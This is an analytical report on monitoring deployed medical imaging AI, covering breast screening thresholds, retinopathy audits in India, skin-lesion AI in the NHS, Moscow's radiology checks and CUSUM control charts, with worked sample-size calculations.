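The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot register a shift that raises or lowers them all.

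A simple model shows how much such a shift can change the AI's results when the threshold stays fixed. It assumes that the scores of healthy women and of women with cancer follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.98. A threshold that flags 6% of healthy women then gives a sensitivity of 91%, close to what the London team measured for screen-detected cancers. From there, all the scores move either up until the AI flags 12% of healthy women, or down by the same distance.

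| | Healthy women flagged | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6.0% | 91% | 0.98 |
| All scores higher | 12.0% | 96% | 0.98 |
| All scores lower | 2.7% | 83% | 0.98 |

London resembled the middle row. In the bottom row, the AI misses almost twice as many cancers as before, although the AUC is still 0.98. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* describes a similar problem with scanned film mammograms, where using one threshold for all sites could produce many false alarms even when the ranking was adequate.

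The AUC also arrives late, because nobody can calculate it without knowing which women have cancer.

### How many cancers it takes

Sensitivity would have shown the difference between those rows, but measuring it takes a lot of women. The calculation that follows does not come from Kelly and colleagues. It assumes that a service knows its AI's normal sensitivity, p₀, and wants to detect a fall to p₁. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of cancers it needs is approximately

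n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% chance. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or 69 cancers. London found 73 cancers among 9,266 women, so 69 would take about 8,760 women. An intact AI would miss about 7 of the 69 and a degraded one about 14, and the service would raise the alarm at 12. (The formula is slightly optimistic. An exact calculation puts the chance of catching the fall at 75%.)

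| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed | Women screened | Wait for diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80%, screen-detected cancers | 69 | 8,760 | 3 months |
| 90% to 85%, screen-detected cancers | 253 | 32,100 | 3 months |
| 54% to 44%, all cancers within 39 months | 154 | 8,900 | 39 months |
| 25% to 15%, interval cancers only | 103 | 35,600 | 39 months |

The London deployment was thus just large enough to detect a ten-point fall, but only by pooling both services and ignoring the change of threshold halfway through. Service 1 alone, with 23 cancers, would have detected such a fall less than half the time. A region the size of Grampian, which screens about 18,600 women a year, would need almost six months to detect a ten-point fall and 21 months to detect a five-point one. By the same formula, a service could detect a rise in the recall rate from 6.5% to 12% after screening about 150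 women, which would take a few days.

Pooling results nationally provides the numbers that a single service lacks. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Chinese news agency report (张, 2026), so it screens 8,760 women in under two days. Pooling works well for a fault that affects everyone, such as a bad update to the AI. If the fault affects only one model of X-ray machine, results from the other machines dilute its effect, and the service has to count 69 cancers on that model alone.

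### The wait for interval cancers

The top two rows of the table leave out the cancers that nobody noticed at screening, which made up 56% of the total in the retrospective test. Finding these cancers and confirming that the other women were healthy both require following every woman for about three years. The test's ISRCTN entry required a second negative screen at least 31 months after the first to confirm that a woman was healthy.

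Short follow-up makes human readers look better than they are. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured Swedish radiologists' sensitivity using different lengths of follow-up. It was 93% when they counted cancers diagnosed within 12 months, 73% within 24 months and 54% within 36 months. The radiologists' decisions stayed the same, but the number of known cancers grew. A service that compared this year's sensitivity, after three months of follow-up, with a figure from five years ago based on full follow-up would see an improvement that had not happened. Kelly and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the old results with the three-month definition.

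Short follow-up also understates the accuracy of a silent AI. If the AI flags a tumour that both readers miss, no one investigates, and the flag counts as a false alarm until the cancer is diagnosed. Once an AI replaces one of the readers, short follow-up can instead overstate its sensitivity, because cancers that the AI and the remaining reader both miss are left out of the early count.

The delay will also affect the largest trial so far. In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial, called EDITH, will first measure cancer detection and recall rates, and the University of Warwick says researchers will then follow the women for another four years.

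### What a new threshold repairs

Resetting the threshold reduced the workload in London, but meeting the target recall rate does not show that sensitivity is intact, because so few of the women recalled have cancer. An AI that scored women at random could also recall exactly 6.7% of them.

As in Grampian, resetting the threshold works only if the scores have kept their order. The AUC of 0.98 suggests that they roughly did in London, but with 73 cancers, its margin of error is about 0.02 by a standard approximation. In the bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.96 would mean a sensitivity of 82% instead of 91% at the same rate of false alarms.

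Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI, ProFound, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. At a common threshold, the AI flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images, 22.7% of the GE images and 5.0% of the Philips images. It failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. A manager who looked only at the flag rates would worry about Siemens and GE instead of Philips.

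Blum and colleagues then gave each machine its own threshold, choosing the one that gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity on these same women. This should make the AI look better than it would on new patients, and a service that knows only its recall rate could not set thresholds this way. With the new thresholds, the AI flagged 12.7% of all mammograms, down from 18.6%. On the Philips machine, however, it still missed 8 of the 33 cancers, and the researchers suggest that programmes may have to stop using an AI on some machines. Their evidence for a lasting fault is weak, since the Philips group included only 35 cancers in all and the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%.

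The Swedish study shows the same danger in three AI systems. When Schurz and colleagues set the thresholds on Philips images and applied them to GE images, false positives fell by 39% to 78%, which a busy clinic would welcome, but cancer detections also fell, by 13% to 33%.

Another weakness of the London target was that it followed the human readers. If readers start recalling fewer women, the AI's threshold has to rise too, and the AI will catch fewer cancers even though it is working properly. A reset can instead match the new scores to the old ones across their whole range. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes such a method, unsupervised prediction alignment, which needs no diagnoses. But the same comparison of scores can also detect a change in how common the disease is. Higher scores may come from a new scanner or from more women having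 cancer, and in the second case aligning the scores will raise the threshold just when more women need recalling.

A direct way to check a new threshold is to count how many of the cancers readers have just found the AI would still flag. When the London team changed its threshold, the AI had scored 3,678 women. At the study's average rate, about 29 of them would have had cancer, some still awaiting biopsy. If the AI had flagged 26 of the 29, its true sensitivity could have been from 73% to 98%.

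## Random audits of an eye-screening AI in southern India

A specialist can usually grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels at the back of the eye, from the same photograph that the AI graded. Experts can therefore measure the AI's accuracy by re-reading an audit sample, without waiting to see whose sight gets worse. A breast-screening service, by contrast, can wait three years to learn which cancers its AI missed.

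Google and its partners audited an AI called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment) this way in Tamil Nadu (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). ARDA has screened more than 600,000 patients there. Aravind Eye Hospitals has worked on the programme with Google and its sister company Verily since 2018.

ARDA grades retinopathy as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow on the retina, and about half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. ARDA also checks for macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina. The programme refers a patient if ARDA rates either eye moderate or worse, detects macular oedema, or cannot grade the photograph.

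A patient's protection against an ARDA error depends on the site. In Aravind's large hospitals, an ophthalmologist examines every patient. In its vision centres, a technician examines the patient and an ophthalmologist reviews the case remotely. The diabetes clinics do no full eye examination, so patients get only a photograph and ARDA's grade. If ARDA misses disease there, probably nobody will notice until the patient's next screening or first symptoms.

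### How the audit worked

About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 photographs at random from all uses of ARDA, including some outside Aravind. Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 certified in the United States, graded each photograph and then tried to settle any disagreements through adjudication. The team dropped photographs with incomplete grades or no consensus, and compared ARDA's grades with the experts' on the rest.

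Aravind's share from January 2019 to July 2023 was 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites. These patients were less than 1% of those screened.

| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, according to the experts | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 97.0% (92.6–99.2%) | 95.9% (93.0–97.4%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 96.4% (95.7–97.0%) | 94.9% (94.1–95.7%) |
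| Cases not referred | 0% | 3.7% |

The right-hand column adds patients with macular oedema to those on the left. ARDA rated four of the 146 severe cases as moderate, but a moderate grade also leads to a referral, so none of the 146 would have gone home without one. (Missing four of 146 would give a sensitivity of 97.3%. The published 97.0% probably leaves out a dozen or so severe cases whose photographs ARDA rejected as ungradable, which it also refers.)

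The 3.7% amounts to about 15 patients, all with macular oedema. At the same rate, ARDA would have failed to refer about 2,000 of the 600,000 people screened, though at sites with a doctor, the doctor would have caught some of them. The estimate of 2,000 is rough because the audit used one photograph per patient, while the programme refers patients based on both eyes.

ARDA could not grade 20.9% of the photographs, while the experts could not grade 13.1%. Among patients over 60, ARDA's ungradable share was 32.5%, compared with 14.9% among younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older people more often have clouding in the eye and pupils that don't open fully. Patients with ungradable photographs are still referred, so the result is mostly unnecessary appointments. But the accuracy figures cover only gradable photographs, so if ARDA began to reject more of the difficult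 ones, its measured sensitivity could rise while more patients were sent to eye clinics. A programme should therefore track sensitivity and also the ungradable share, which it can measure daily without experts.

### What zero misses in 146 means

An AI may miss some cases even if an audit finds none. If the AI fails to refer a share m of severe cases, the chance of finding no such failure among 146 is (1 − m)¹⁴⁶, which falls to 5% when m is 2.0%. The audit is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. When an audit finds no missed cases, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

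Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative disease since 2019, assuming it missed none. A 2% miss rate would still be good for a screening programme, but it would mean that about 450 of these patients, who are at risk of going blind, were not referred.

### What a quarterly sample can detect

The 400 photographs audited each quarter would include about 13 severe cases if patients elsewhere resemble Aravind's, and about 8 of those would come from Aravind itself. Suppose the programme raises an alarm whenever ARDA under-grades at least two of the 13. At ARDA's normal sensitivity of 97%, there would be a false alarm in about 6% of quarters. If sensitivity fell to 87%, the alarm would go off in only 52% of quarters, so the first audit would miss this serious fault almost half the time. Detecting the fall reliably would take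 about 32 severe cases, or 1,000 random photographs, by the sample-size formula used for London.

The audit is better at detecting a fall in specificity, because about 335 of the 400 photographs are gradable and show no severe disease. ARDA wrongly rates about 12 of these as severe, and that would rise to about 33 if specificity fell to 90%. But the AI's flag rate would show the same rise sooner and at no cost.

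Faults at a single site are much harder to detect. Each of the 45 sites contributed an average of about 100 photographs over the whole period, including about three severe cases. If one clinic's camera had gone out of focus enough to hide disease, the audit results would barely have changed, and diabetes clinics had no doctor's examination as a backup.

The published figures are averages over more than four and a half years. If all four under-graded cases had come from the last 13 months, sensitivity would have fallen from 100% to about 88%, but the published figure would still be 97.0%. Brant and colleagues warn of drift. Their team collected the sample quarterly, so it could have published quarterly results too, even with wide intervals.

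The consensus rule probably makes ARDA look more accurate than it is. Experts tend to disagree about blurred photographs and borderline disease, which are presumably also the cases an AI is most likely to get wrong. One remedy would be to report the results twice, counting every disputed photograph first in ARDA's favour and then against it.

The experts also saw only the photographs. Each photograph covers 45 degrees of the retina, so both ARDA and the experts can underestimate disease near the retina's edge. The experts judged macular oedema by fatty deposits near the centre of the retina, which is less reliable than the cross-sectional scans that eye hospitals use.

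Several of the paper's authors work for Google or Verily. An audit that decides whether a product stays in use would be more credible if someone other than the developer drew the sample. Still, these affiliations are no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and publishing such numbers is unusual. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report of its kind for an approved eye AI.

An audit's precision depends on the size of its sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* announces licences to partners in India and Thailand, who aim for 6 million screenings over ten years. A sample of 400 would measure average accuracy across those screenings about as precisely as it does at Aravind, but each percentage point of error would affect many more people.

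### Sampling some cases more heavily

Most of the experts' time in a simple random audit goes on healthy eyes with low scores. A stratified sample uses that time better. The programme divides the photographs into groups (strata), re-reads a larger share of the informative ones, and then corrects for having done so. Each re-read photograph gets a weight equal to the inverse of its sampling probability, so if experts re-read one in 40 photographs from a group, each of those stands for 40. The estimate is then

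sensitivity = (total weight of the diseased cases that the AI flagged) ÷ (total weight of all diseased cases)

Suppose an AI scores 30,000 photographs in a quarter, which is close to ARDA's average at Aravind, and flags those it classifies as severe. The programme can have experts read 400 of the photographs.

| AI score | Photographs | Re-read | Weight | Severe cases found | Estimated severe cases |
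|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 3,000 | 150 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Low | 25,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,060, or 94%. Without the weights it would be 25 / 28, or 89%, because the sample deliberately over-represents borderline cases. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 14 severe cases, and the AI would miss fewer than one of them on average. If the low-scoring group has no severe cases, stratifying reduces the standard error from about 6 percentage points to 3, and a simple random audit would need about 1,500 photographs to match that.

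By the calculation used above, finding no severe cases among 200 low scores is still compatible with a rate of 1.5%, which would mean about 370 more missed cases and a true sensitivity of 70%. A single severe case among those 200 would count as 125 missed cases and lower the estimate to 84%. An audit therefore has to keep re-reading many low-scoring images and combine several quarters of results before the total is reliable.

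The same method works for cameras and sites. A programme could re-read one in ten photographs from a new camera during its first months and one in a hundred elsewhere, then weight the results to get an unbiased overall figure. It could also re-read a larger share of photographs from small clinics, starting with those that have no doctor.

### Why re-reading the flagged cases is not enough

Re-reading only the photographs that the AI flagged measures how often a flag is right, not how many cases the AI missed. In the example, experts would find severe disease in half of the flagged photographs whether the AI had missed 60 severe cases or 600, because every missed case is among the photographs they didn't re-read. Using only flagged photographs to estimate sensitivity leads to verification bias, the error that arises when the AI's result affects who gets a confirmed diagnosis.

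Re-reading cases where the AI and a human disagree is better but still incomplete. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, tested a retinopathy AI on 736,083 images from a Chinese screening programme. Measured against the human grades, the AI's sensitivity was 79.6%. Ophthalmologists then reviewed random samples of the disagreements and found that the human grader had been wrong in 63.6% of the AI's supposed misses. Extrapolating from these samples to the full dataset raised the estimated sensitivity to 92.1%.

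But nobody sampled the 632,457 images that both the AI and the graders had called negative. If 1% of those showed disease that needed a referral, the AI's sensitivity would be back at about 80%.

### Skin-lesion AI in the NHS

Verification bias is a practical concern in England, where some hospitals let an AI discharge patients. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions that a GP suspects are cancer. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) audited DERM's first three months at a hospital trust in north-west England, covering 1,230 lesions. DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 95.3% and its specificity was 21%, but both figures come from the 353 lesions with biopsy results. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so across all referrals the specificity is much higher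 and the sensitivity is probably lower.

Dermatologists at this trust reviewed every lesion that DERM would have discharged, which led to the diagnosis of four cancers that DERM had classified as benign. The published figures imply that the biopsied group had about 149 cancers, and that DERM missed seven of them. Without the review, the four cancers would not have been counted, and DERM's measured sensitivity would have risen to about 98%.

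The manufacturer's own data set is much larger and also depends on human review. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.9% on 1,889 melanomas from December 2023 to November 2025. A dermatologist gave every lesion a second reading to avoid verification bias, but 22.5% still had no confirmed outcome.

Autonomous use removes that second reading. West Middlesex University Hospital began discharging patients without a dermatologist's input in July 2025, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (2025). In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced a roll-out across the NHS's South East region, which it called the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history.

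A random audit could replace the second reading. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) outlines one in which dermatologists fully assess a sample of 660 lesions that the AI has labelled benign. The audit monitors the negative predictive value, here the share of lesions labelled benign that are not melanomas. A sample of this size gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99.8% to 99%. In simulations with a sample every three months, detecting a fall to 98% took 109 days on average, and detecting a fall to 96% took 45.

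Small drops in these percentages represent large failures. A fall from 99.8% to 99% means five times as many melanomas among the same number of discharged lesions. Only about 2.5% of the lesions in this population are melanomas, so an AI that assigned labels at random would have a negative predictive value of 97.5%. The fastest detection times in the simulations are therefore for an AI that does worse than chance.

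The audit would be fairly cheap. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS, lists a price of £17 for a second reading by the company's dermatologist. The 660 lesions would come from about 570 patients, so the readings would cost just under £10,000 a round, before any appointments or biopsies. For patients with black or brown skin, the sampling rate is in effect 100%, because NICE requires a clinician to review every case while the company gathers more evidence. It requires this because so few of the cancers in the existing data come from these patients.

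## Monthly checks of radiology AI across Moscow

Moscow checks dozens of imaging AI products at once, combining expert re-reading of small samples with several checks that take less work. Since 2020 the city has connected products from many companies to a single radiology network, and a centre run by its health department has tested and monitored them. This appears to be the largest city-run scheme of its kind with detailed published results.

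### Entry and removal

*A methodology for selection and quality control of the radiological computer vision* (Andreychenko, Logunova and colleagues, 2022) describes the first year, when 21 developers entered 40 products. The centre's staff first used five examinations to check that a product displayed its results properly. They then ran it on 100 local examinations, half of which showed the disease. A product with an AUC above 0.81 could move on to live images, and one with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.8 could return after revision. Of the 40 products, 15 passed.

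Staff also tried the AI on two examinations from each of 295 machines. Images from 32% of the mammography machines, 29% of the X-ray machines and 11% of the CT scanners were incompatible with the AI. Andreychenko and colleagues concluded that developers need sample images from every machine, not just one example of each model. The same problem arose in Grampian, where a software upgrade changed the images from a familiar model of machine.

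The centre checks each live product monthly. If more than 10% of examinations have technical defects, it checks weekly until the rate drops, and if the defects persist, it disconnects the product. In the first year the state paid developers for each examination analysed, so disconnection presumably cost them money.

Andreychenko and colleagues do not name any product that the centre disconnected, and neither do two later studies of mammography AI, so outsiders can't tell how often the centre disconnects products or how long a failing one stays connected. The published histories also describe products that succeeded. Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues report in *Independent evaluation of the accuracy of 5 artificial intelligence software* (2024) that when the centre tested seven chest X-ray products, two of the companies declined to have their results published.

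The scheme has since grown. The city's AI services had processed nearly 18 million examinations by early 2026, according to a HealthManagement article (2026) that gives the city's side. In October 2026, a radiologist at the centre said there were more than 70 services, in *Врач Чурляева*, a report by the news agency Агентство «Москва». A national platform now offers 19 services to hospitals in 78 regions, according to Москва 24's *Собянин* (December 2026). Those hospitals presumably have many machines that have not been tried in Moscow.

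### A mammography AI under four checks

Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* (2026), follow one product, Third Opinion Mammograms, through 29 months of testing and monitoring. The AI reads each mammogram first, then a radiologist reads it with the AI's output available and makes the decision.

Software logged every processing failure for 25 months. An expert radiologist scored 80 mammograms in each of six months. Staff repeated the 100-image test whenever the developer changed the AI's architecture. After AI reading entered Moscow's compulsory health insurance programme, software compared the AI's conclusions with the radiologists' every month for nine months, and an expert reviewed the most serious disagreements.

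The city's health department funded the study, and four of the twelve authors work for the developer. According to the paper, these four supplied information about the AI and took no part in the analysis, but all twelve wrote the manuscript. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 404,502 mammograms from 206 medical organisations, while the text gives 429,027 from 238, plus 547,909 from the insurance programme. The gap is too small to change the percentages much, but it raises some doubt about the log's completeness, which is its main merit.

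### Logging failures

The technical defects in the log are either complete failures, in which the AI returns no result, or partial failures, in which it analyses only some of the four standard views. Partial failures are more dangerous because the AI may return a normal-looking result without analysing the view that shows the tumour.

Defects exceeded the 10% limit in one of the 25 months, when partial failures reached 11.1%. The average defect rate fell from 3.0% to 0.8% over the study.

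Automatic logging is a large improvement on the earlier method. In 2021, staff looked for defects in samples of 20 mammograms (Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2023, *Technological defects in software based on artificial intelligence*). If 10% of all mammograms had a defect, 12% of these samples would contain no defective mammograms.

The 10% limit leaves much of this precision unused. The AI received about 17,000 mammograms a month, so a defect rate of 1% means about 170 defects, with a standard deviation of 13. If the rate doubled, the increase would be clear from the log within the month, but no one would have to act until defects exceeded 1,700 a month. A limit based on the product's own usual rate would be far more sensitive.

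A jump in defects doesn't show what caused it. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) applies the same scheme to another product, Celsus. Defects peaked in the first five months and jumped again in months 12 and 19. The causes included badly configured X-ray machines, wrong settings chosen by technicians, faults in the image archive and errors by the developer.

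In the Celsus study, the defect rate was a share of the examinations submitted to the AI, so it would leave out images that never left the clinic, like those lost in Grampian's live study. The log also records a success when the AI analyses all four views on time but misses the cancer.

The federal regulator, Roszdravnadzor, wants failure data from medical AI across Russia. In September 2025 it still needed to build a platform to receive the data, according to GxP News' *Roszdravnadzor pushes for automated monitoring of AI medical systems in Russia* (2025).

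### The 100-image test

The test set contains mammograms from 100 women, 50 of them with cancer. To pass, the AI must score above 0.80 on both AUC and accuracy (the share of all cases it classifies correctly). Its results must also be within 10% of those the developer claims.

| Test | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Largest shortfall from the developer's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
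| 1 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 11% |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 12% |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 3% |

Vasilev and colleagues count the third test as a pass, although specificity was 11% below the developer's claim. The AI broke the same rule on specificity in the fifth test, and on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the sixth. The developer then released another update, which passed. Vasilev and colleagues mention no suspension in the meantime.

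Under the 10% rule, a developer can make the test easier to pass by claiming lower performance. This developer had raised its claims between the fourth and sixth tests, for instance from 0.88 to 0.92 for specificity. The software would have passed the sixth test on every measure if it had been judged against the older claims. A fixed minimum for sensitivity would be harder to get around.

The study's strongest evidence of degradation is the drop in sensitivity from 90% to 81% between the fifth and sixth tests, but this could be due to chance. The test measures accuracy to within about 8 percentage points, but sensitivity depends on only 50 cancers, so the 81% has a margin of error of about 12 points. A set of 50 cancers would reveal a fall from 90% to 80% only about 56% of the time, by the calculation used for London. Listing which cancers each version missed, as the Norwegian comparison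 did, would have made better use of so few cases.

The overall rise in AUC from 0.83 to 0.92 is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The test set is probably the public one used in the Celsus study, which has the same size, typical patient age and age range. Nothing suggests that either developer trained its AI on those images, but after several rounds of testing and feedback, an AI can perform better on a particular set of images than on new patients. A private test set, partly replaced every year, would reduce this risk.

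The choice of threshold also makes the results look better. In each test, staff picked the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on those same 100 images. The test therefore cannot detect the fault that occurred in Grampian and London, because if an update raised every score, staff would pick a higher threshold and measure the same accuracy as before.

An AI can correctly score an image as abnormal without locating the abnormality. Arzamasov and colleagues tested five chest X-ray products on 100 images, half of which showed a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be cancer. Based on the products' scores, the best AUC was 0.956. Three radiologists then checked whether each product had marked the actual nodule and labelled it as one, and the best AUC dropped to 0.812. Since no product marked anything on the healthy images, this implies that the best product correctly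 marked and labelled about 62% of the nodules. Part of the drop came from a switch to the developers' own thresholds, so the two AUCs are not strictly comparable, but the 62% is closer to what a radiologist would see on the screen.

### One expert and 80 mammograms

For the clinical score, an expert rates how well the AI located any abnormality and how well it interpreted the mammogram. Each rating runs from 0 to 1. If L and I are the averages of the two ratings over the month's 80 mammograms, then

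clinical score = (L + I) / 2 × 100%

The criteria for entering the insurance programme include a clinical score above 80%. The AI's score was 54.38% in the first scored month and 80.36% in the sixth. The paper reports a mean of 72.46% across all six months, so the four months in between averaged about 75%. The AI met the criterion only at the end, by about a third of a point. With 80 mammograms, the margin of error can be as large as 9 points, so the true final score may have been as low as 72%.

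The abstract presents entry into the insurance programme as the culmination of the study, but the text dates it to June 2023, six months after testing began and only about two months after monitoring began. If this product did enter in June 2023, it probably entered well before its score reached 80%. Celsus entered the programme in January 2023 with a score of about 72, so the centre either introduced the 80% criterion later or did not enforce it.

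A single expert is also a weak reference. In the Celsus study, the clinical score dipped in months 15 and 16, which the researchers attribute to a new expert taking over, so the AI itself may not have got worse. If both experts had scored the same mammograms for a month or two around the handover, the centre could have measured the difference between them and corrected for it.

The 80 mammograms also don't appear to be a simple random sample, although the paper describes them as randomly selected. They were split 75:25 between the two classes (with and without signs of disease), whereas only about 9% of all monitored mammograms had a category other than negative or benign. Including extra abnormal cases is sensible, but without the weighting described for the Indian audits, the score doesn't measure performance on ordinary patients.

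The timing of the expert's scoring is a more serious limitation. The expert scored cases at the start and end of monitoring and after updates to the AI, which left 19 of the 25 months without a clinical score. This schedule suits faults that the developer introduces. In Grampian, though, the X-ray upgrade came without any change to the AI, and a similar upgrade in Moscow could have gone unscored for months. Celsus was scored on 20 mammograms a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022. Even then, if each mammogram counted as right or wrong, a month's sample of 80 would reveal a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% only about two times in three.

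In September 2026 Russia's health minister said that the quality of Moscow's AI is checked almost every minute, Агентство «Москва» reported in *Собянин*. That may be true of the failure log, but the published expert scoring for this product covers 480 mammograms in just over two years.

### When the AI and the radiologist disagree

In the insurance programme, the AI and the radiologist each assign every mammogram a BI-RADS category, on a standard scale where 1 is negative and 5 is highly suggestive of cancer. Software compares the two categories every month and flags "critical" discrepancies, presumably pairs such as 1 and 5. These averaged 0.08% of mammograms, or roughly 440 of the 547,909.

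An expert agreed with the radiologist in 49.9% of the critical discrepancies, with the AI in 32.2%, and apparently with neither in the other 18% or so. By these figures, the expert preferred the AI's reading to the radiologist's on roughly 140 mammograms in nine months. If doctors acted on these readings in time, some of the women may have benefited.

The 0.08% is the rate of critical discrepancies, not the AI's overall error rate. In its best test, the AI wrongly flagged 9% of the healthy women, more than a hundred times that rate. It may perform better in routine screening than on the test images, but hardly by that much, so most of its errors must either fall outside the definition of "critical" or go uncorrected by the radiologist. Ordinary disagreement was much more common in the Celsus study, where radiologists who chose to give feedback disagreed with the AI 20.8% of the time.

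The expert saw only cases on which the AI and the first radiologist had already disagreed, and these are likely to be unusually difficult. The 49.9% therefore may not show how much radiologists normally differ from one another, although Vasilev and colleagues take it as evidence of this. The same problem affects the paper's kappa of 0.08. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. The monthly values ranged from −0.45 to 1.00, which suggests that some months had only a handful of cases.

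The discrepancy rate is more useful as an alarm. It varied between 0.01% and 0.18%, or about 6 to 110 cases a month if volumes were steady. Chance alone would usually keep the number between 35 and 63, so something changed from month to month, whether in the AI, the radiologists, the patients or the way the software made the comparison. The paper doesn't explain the variation, and finding its cause would have been a good test of the scheme.

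The review cannot find errors that the AI and the radiologist share. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, the AI misses 120 of them, the radiologist misses 150, and both miss the same 60. Even if the software picked out every disagreement, the expert would see only the 60 cancers that the AI alone missed and the 90 that the radiologist alone missed, while the 60 that both missed would count as agreements. Because the radiologist can see the AI's output, agreement may also rise as accuracy falls.

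The centre could find shared errors by having experts re-read a random sample of the cases on which the AI and the radiologist agreed, or by looking for interval cancers. It already has access to the city's cancer registry, which supplied the pathology reports for the Celsus test set. According to HealthManagement, both AI and a radiologist have read more than a million mammograms. The centre could link these to the registry. The Celsus study did not record interval cancers or recall rates.

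Some chest X-rays in Moscow have no radiologist's reading to compare with the AI's. Since May 2024, AI has sorted chest X-rays there into normal and abnormal. According to HealthManagement, the normal reports go straight into the patient's record, while a radiologist reads the abnormal ones. The article puts the accuracy of the normal results at close to 100% but does not say how this was measured. As in the Indian diabetes clinics, a missed case will probably go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms.

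## Control charts: the FDA's CUSUM tool for imaging AI

Moscow's 10% limit on technical defects doesn't depend on a product's usual defect rate. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits based on the measure's past values. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s, and hospitals later adopted them to monitor surgical results. Researchers at the FDA have tested one type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, on a mammography AI and released a free tool for designing CUSUM charts.

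### Ordinary variation and the Shewhart chart

Quality engineers distinguish two kinds of variation, and Feng and colleagues apply the distinction to clinical AI. Common-cause variation is the predictable scatter of a system working as intended. Special-cause variation is an unexpected change in the system, such as new treatment guidelines. A control chart should signal only special-cause variation.

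The oldest design is the Shewhart chart, named after Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs. A hospital measures the average and standard deviation during a stable period, draws limits three standard deviations above and below the average, and investigates any point outside them. If the measure follows a bell curve, about 0.27% of points, or one in 370, fall outside by chance. The chart's average run length, the expected number of points until it signals, is therefore 370 when nothing has changed. After a real change, it should be as short as possible.

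Grampian screened about 71 women per working day. If the AI normally recalls 11% of them, the daily recall rate has a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at 22%. A jump to 30% on every machine at once would probably exceed that limit on the first day.

This chart is much slower to detect small lasting changes. Suppose the recall rate rises to just under 13%, half a standard deviation above normal. The chance of crossing a limit on any given day is then about 0.6%, so the average wait for an alarm is 155 working days, or more than seven months. Most of the points during that time are above the old average, but the chart misses this pattern because it tests each day separately.

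### Adding up small deviations

A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of the deviations. In its basic form, for detecting a rise,

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + w(t)), with S(0) = 0

w(t) = (x(t) − μ₀) / σ − k

where x(t) is the new value, μ₀ the normal average and σ the normal standard deviation. The reference value k is an allowance subtracted at every step. Without a change, the average step is −k, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. If the average rises by more than k standard deviations, the sum starts to climb, and the chart signals when it passes a limit h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

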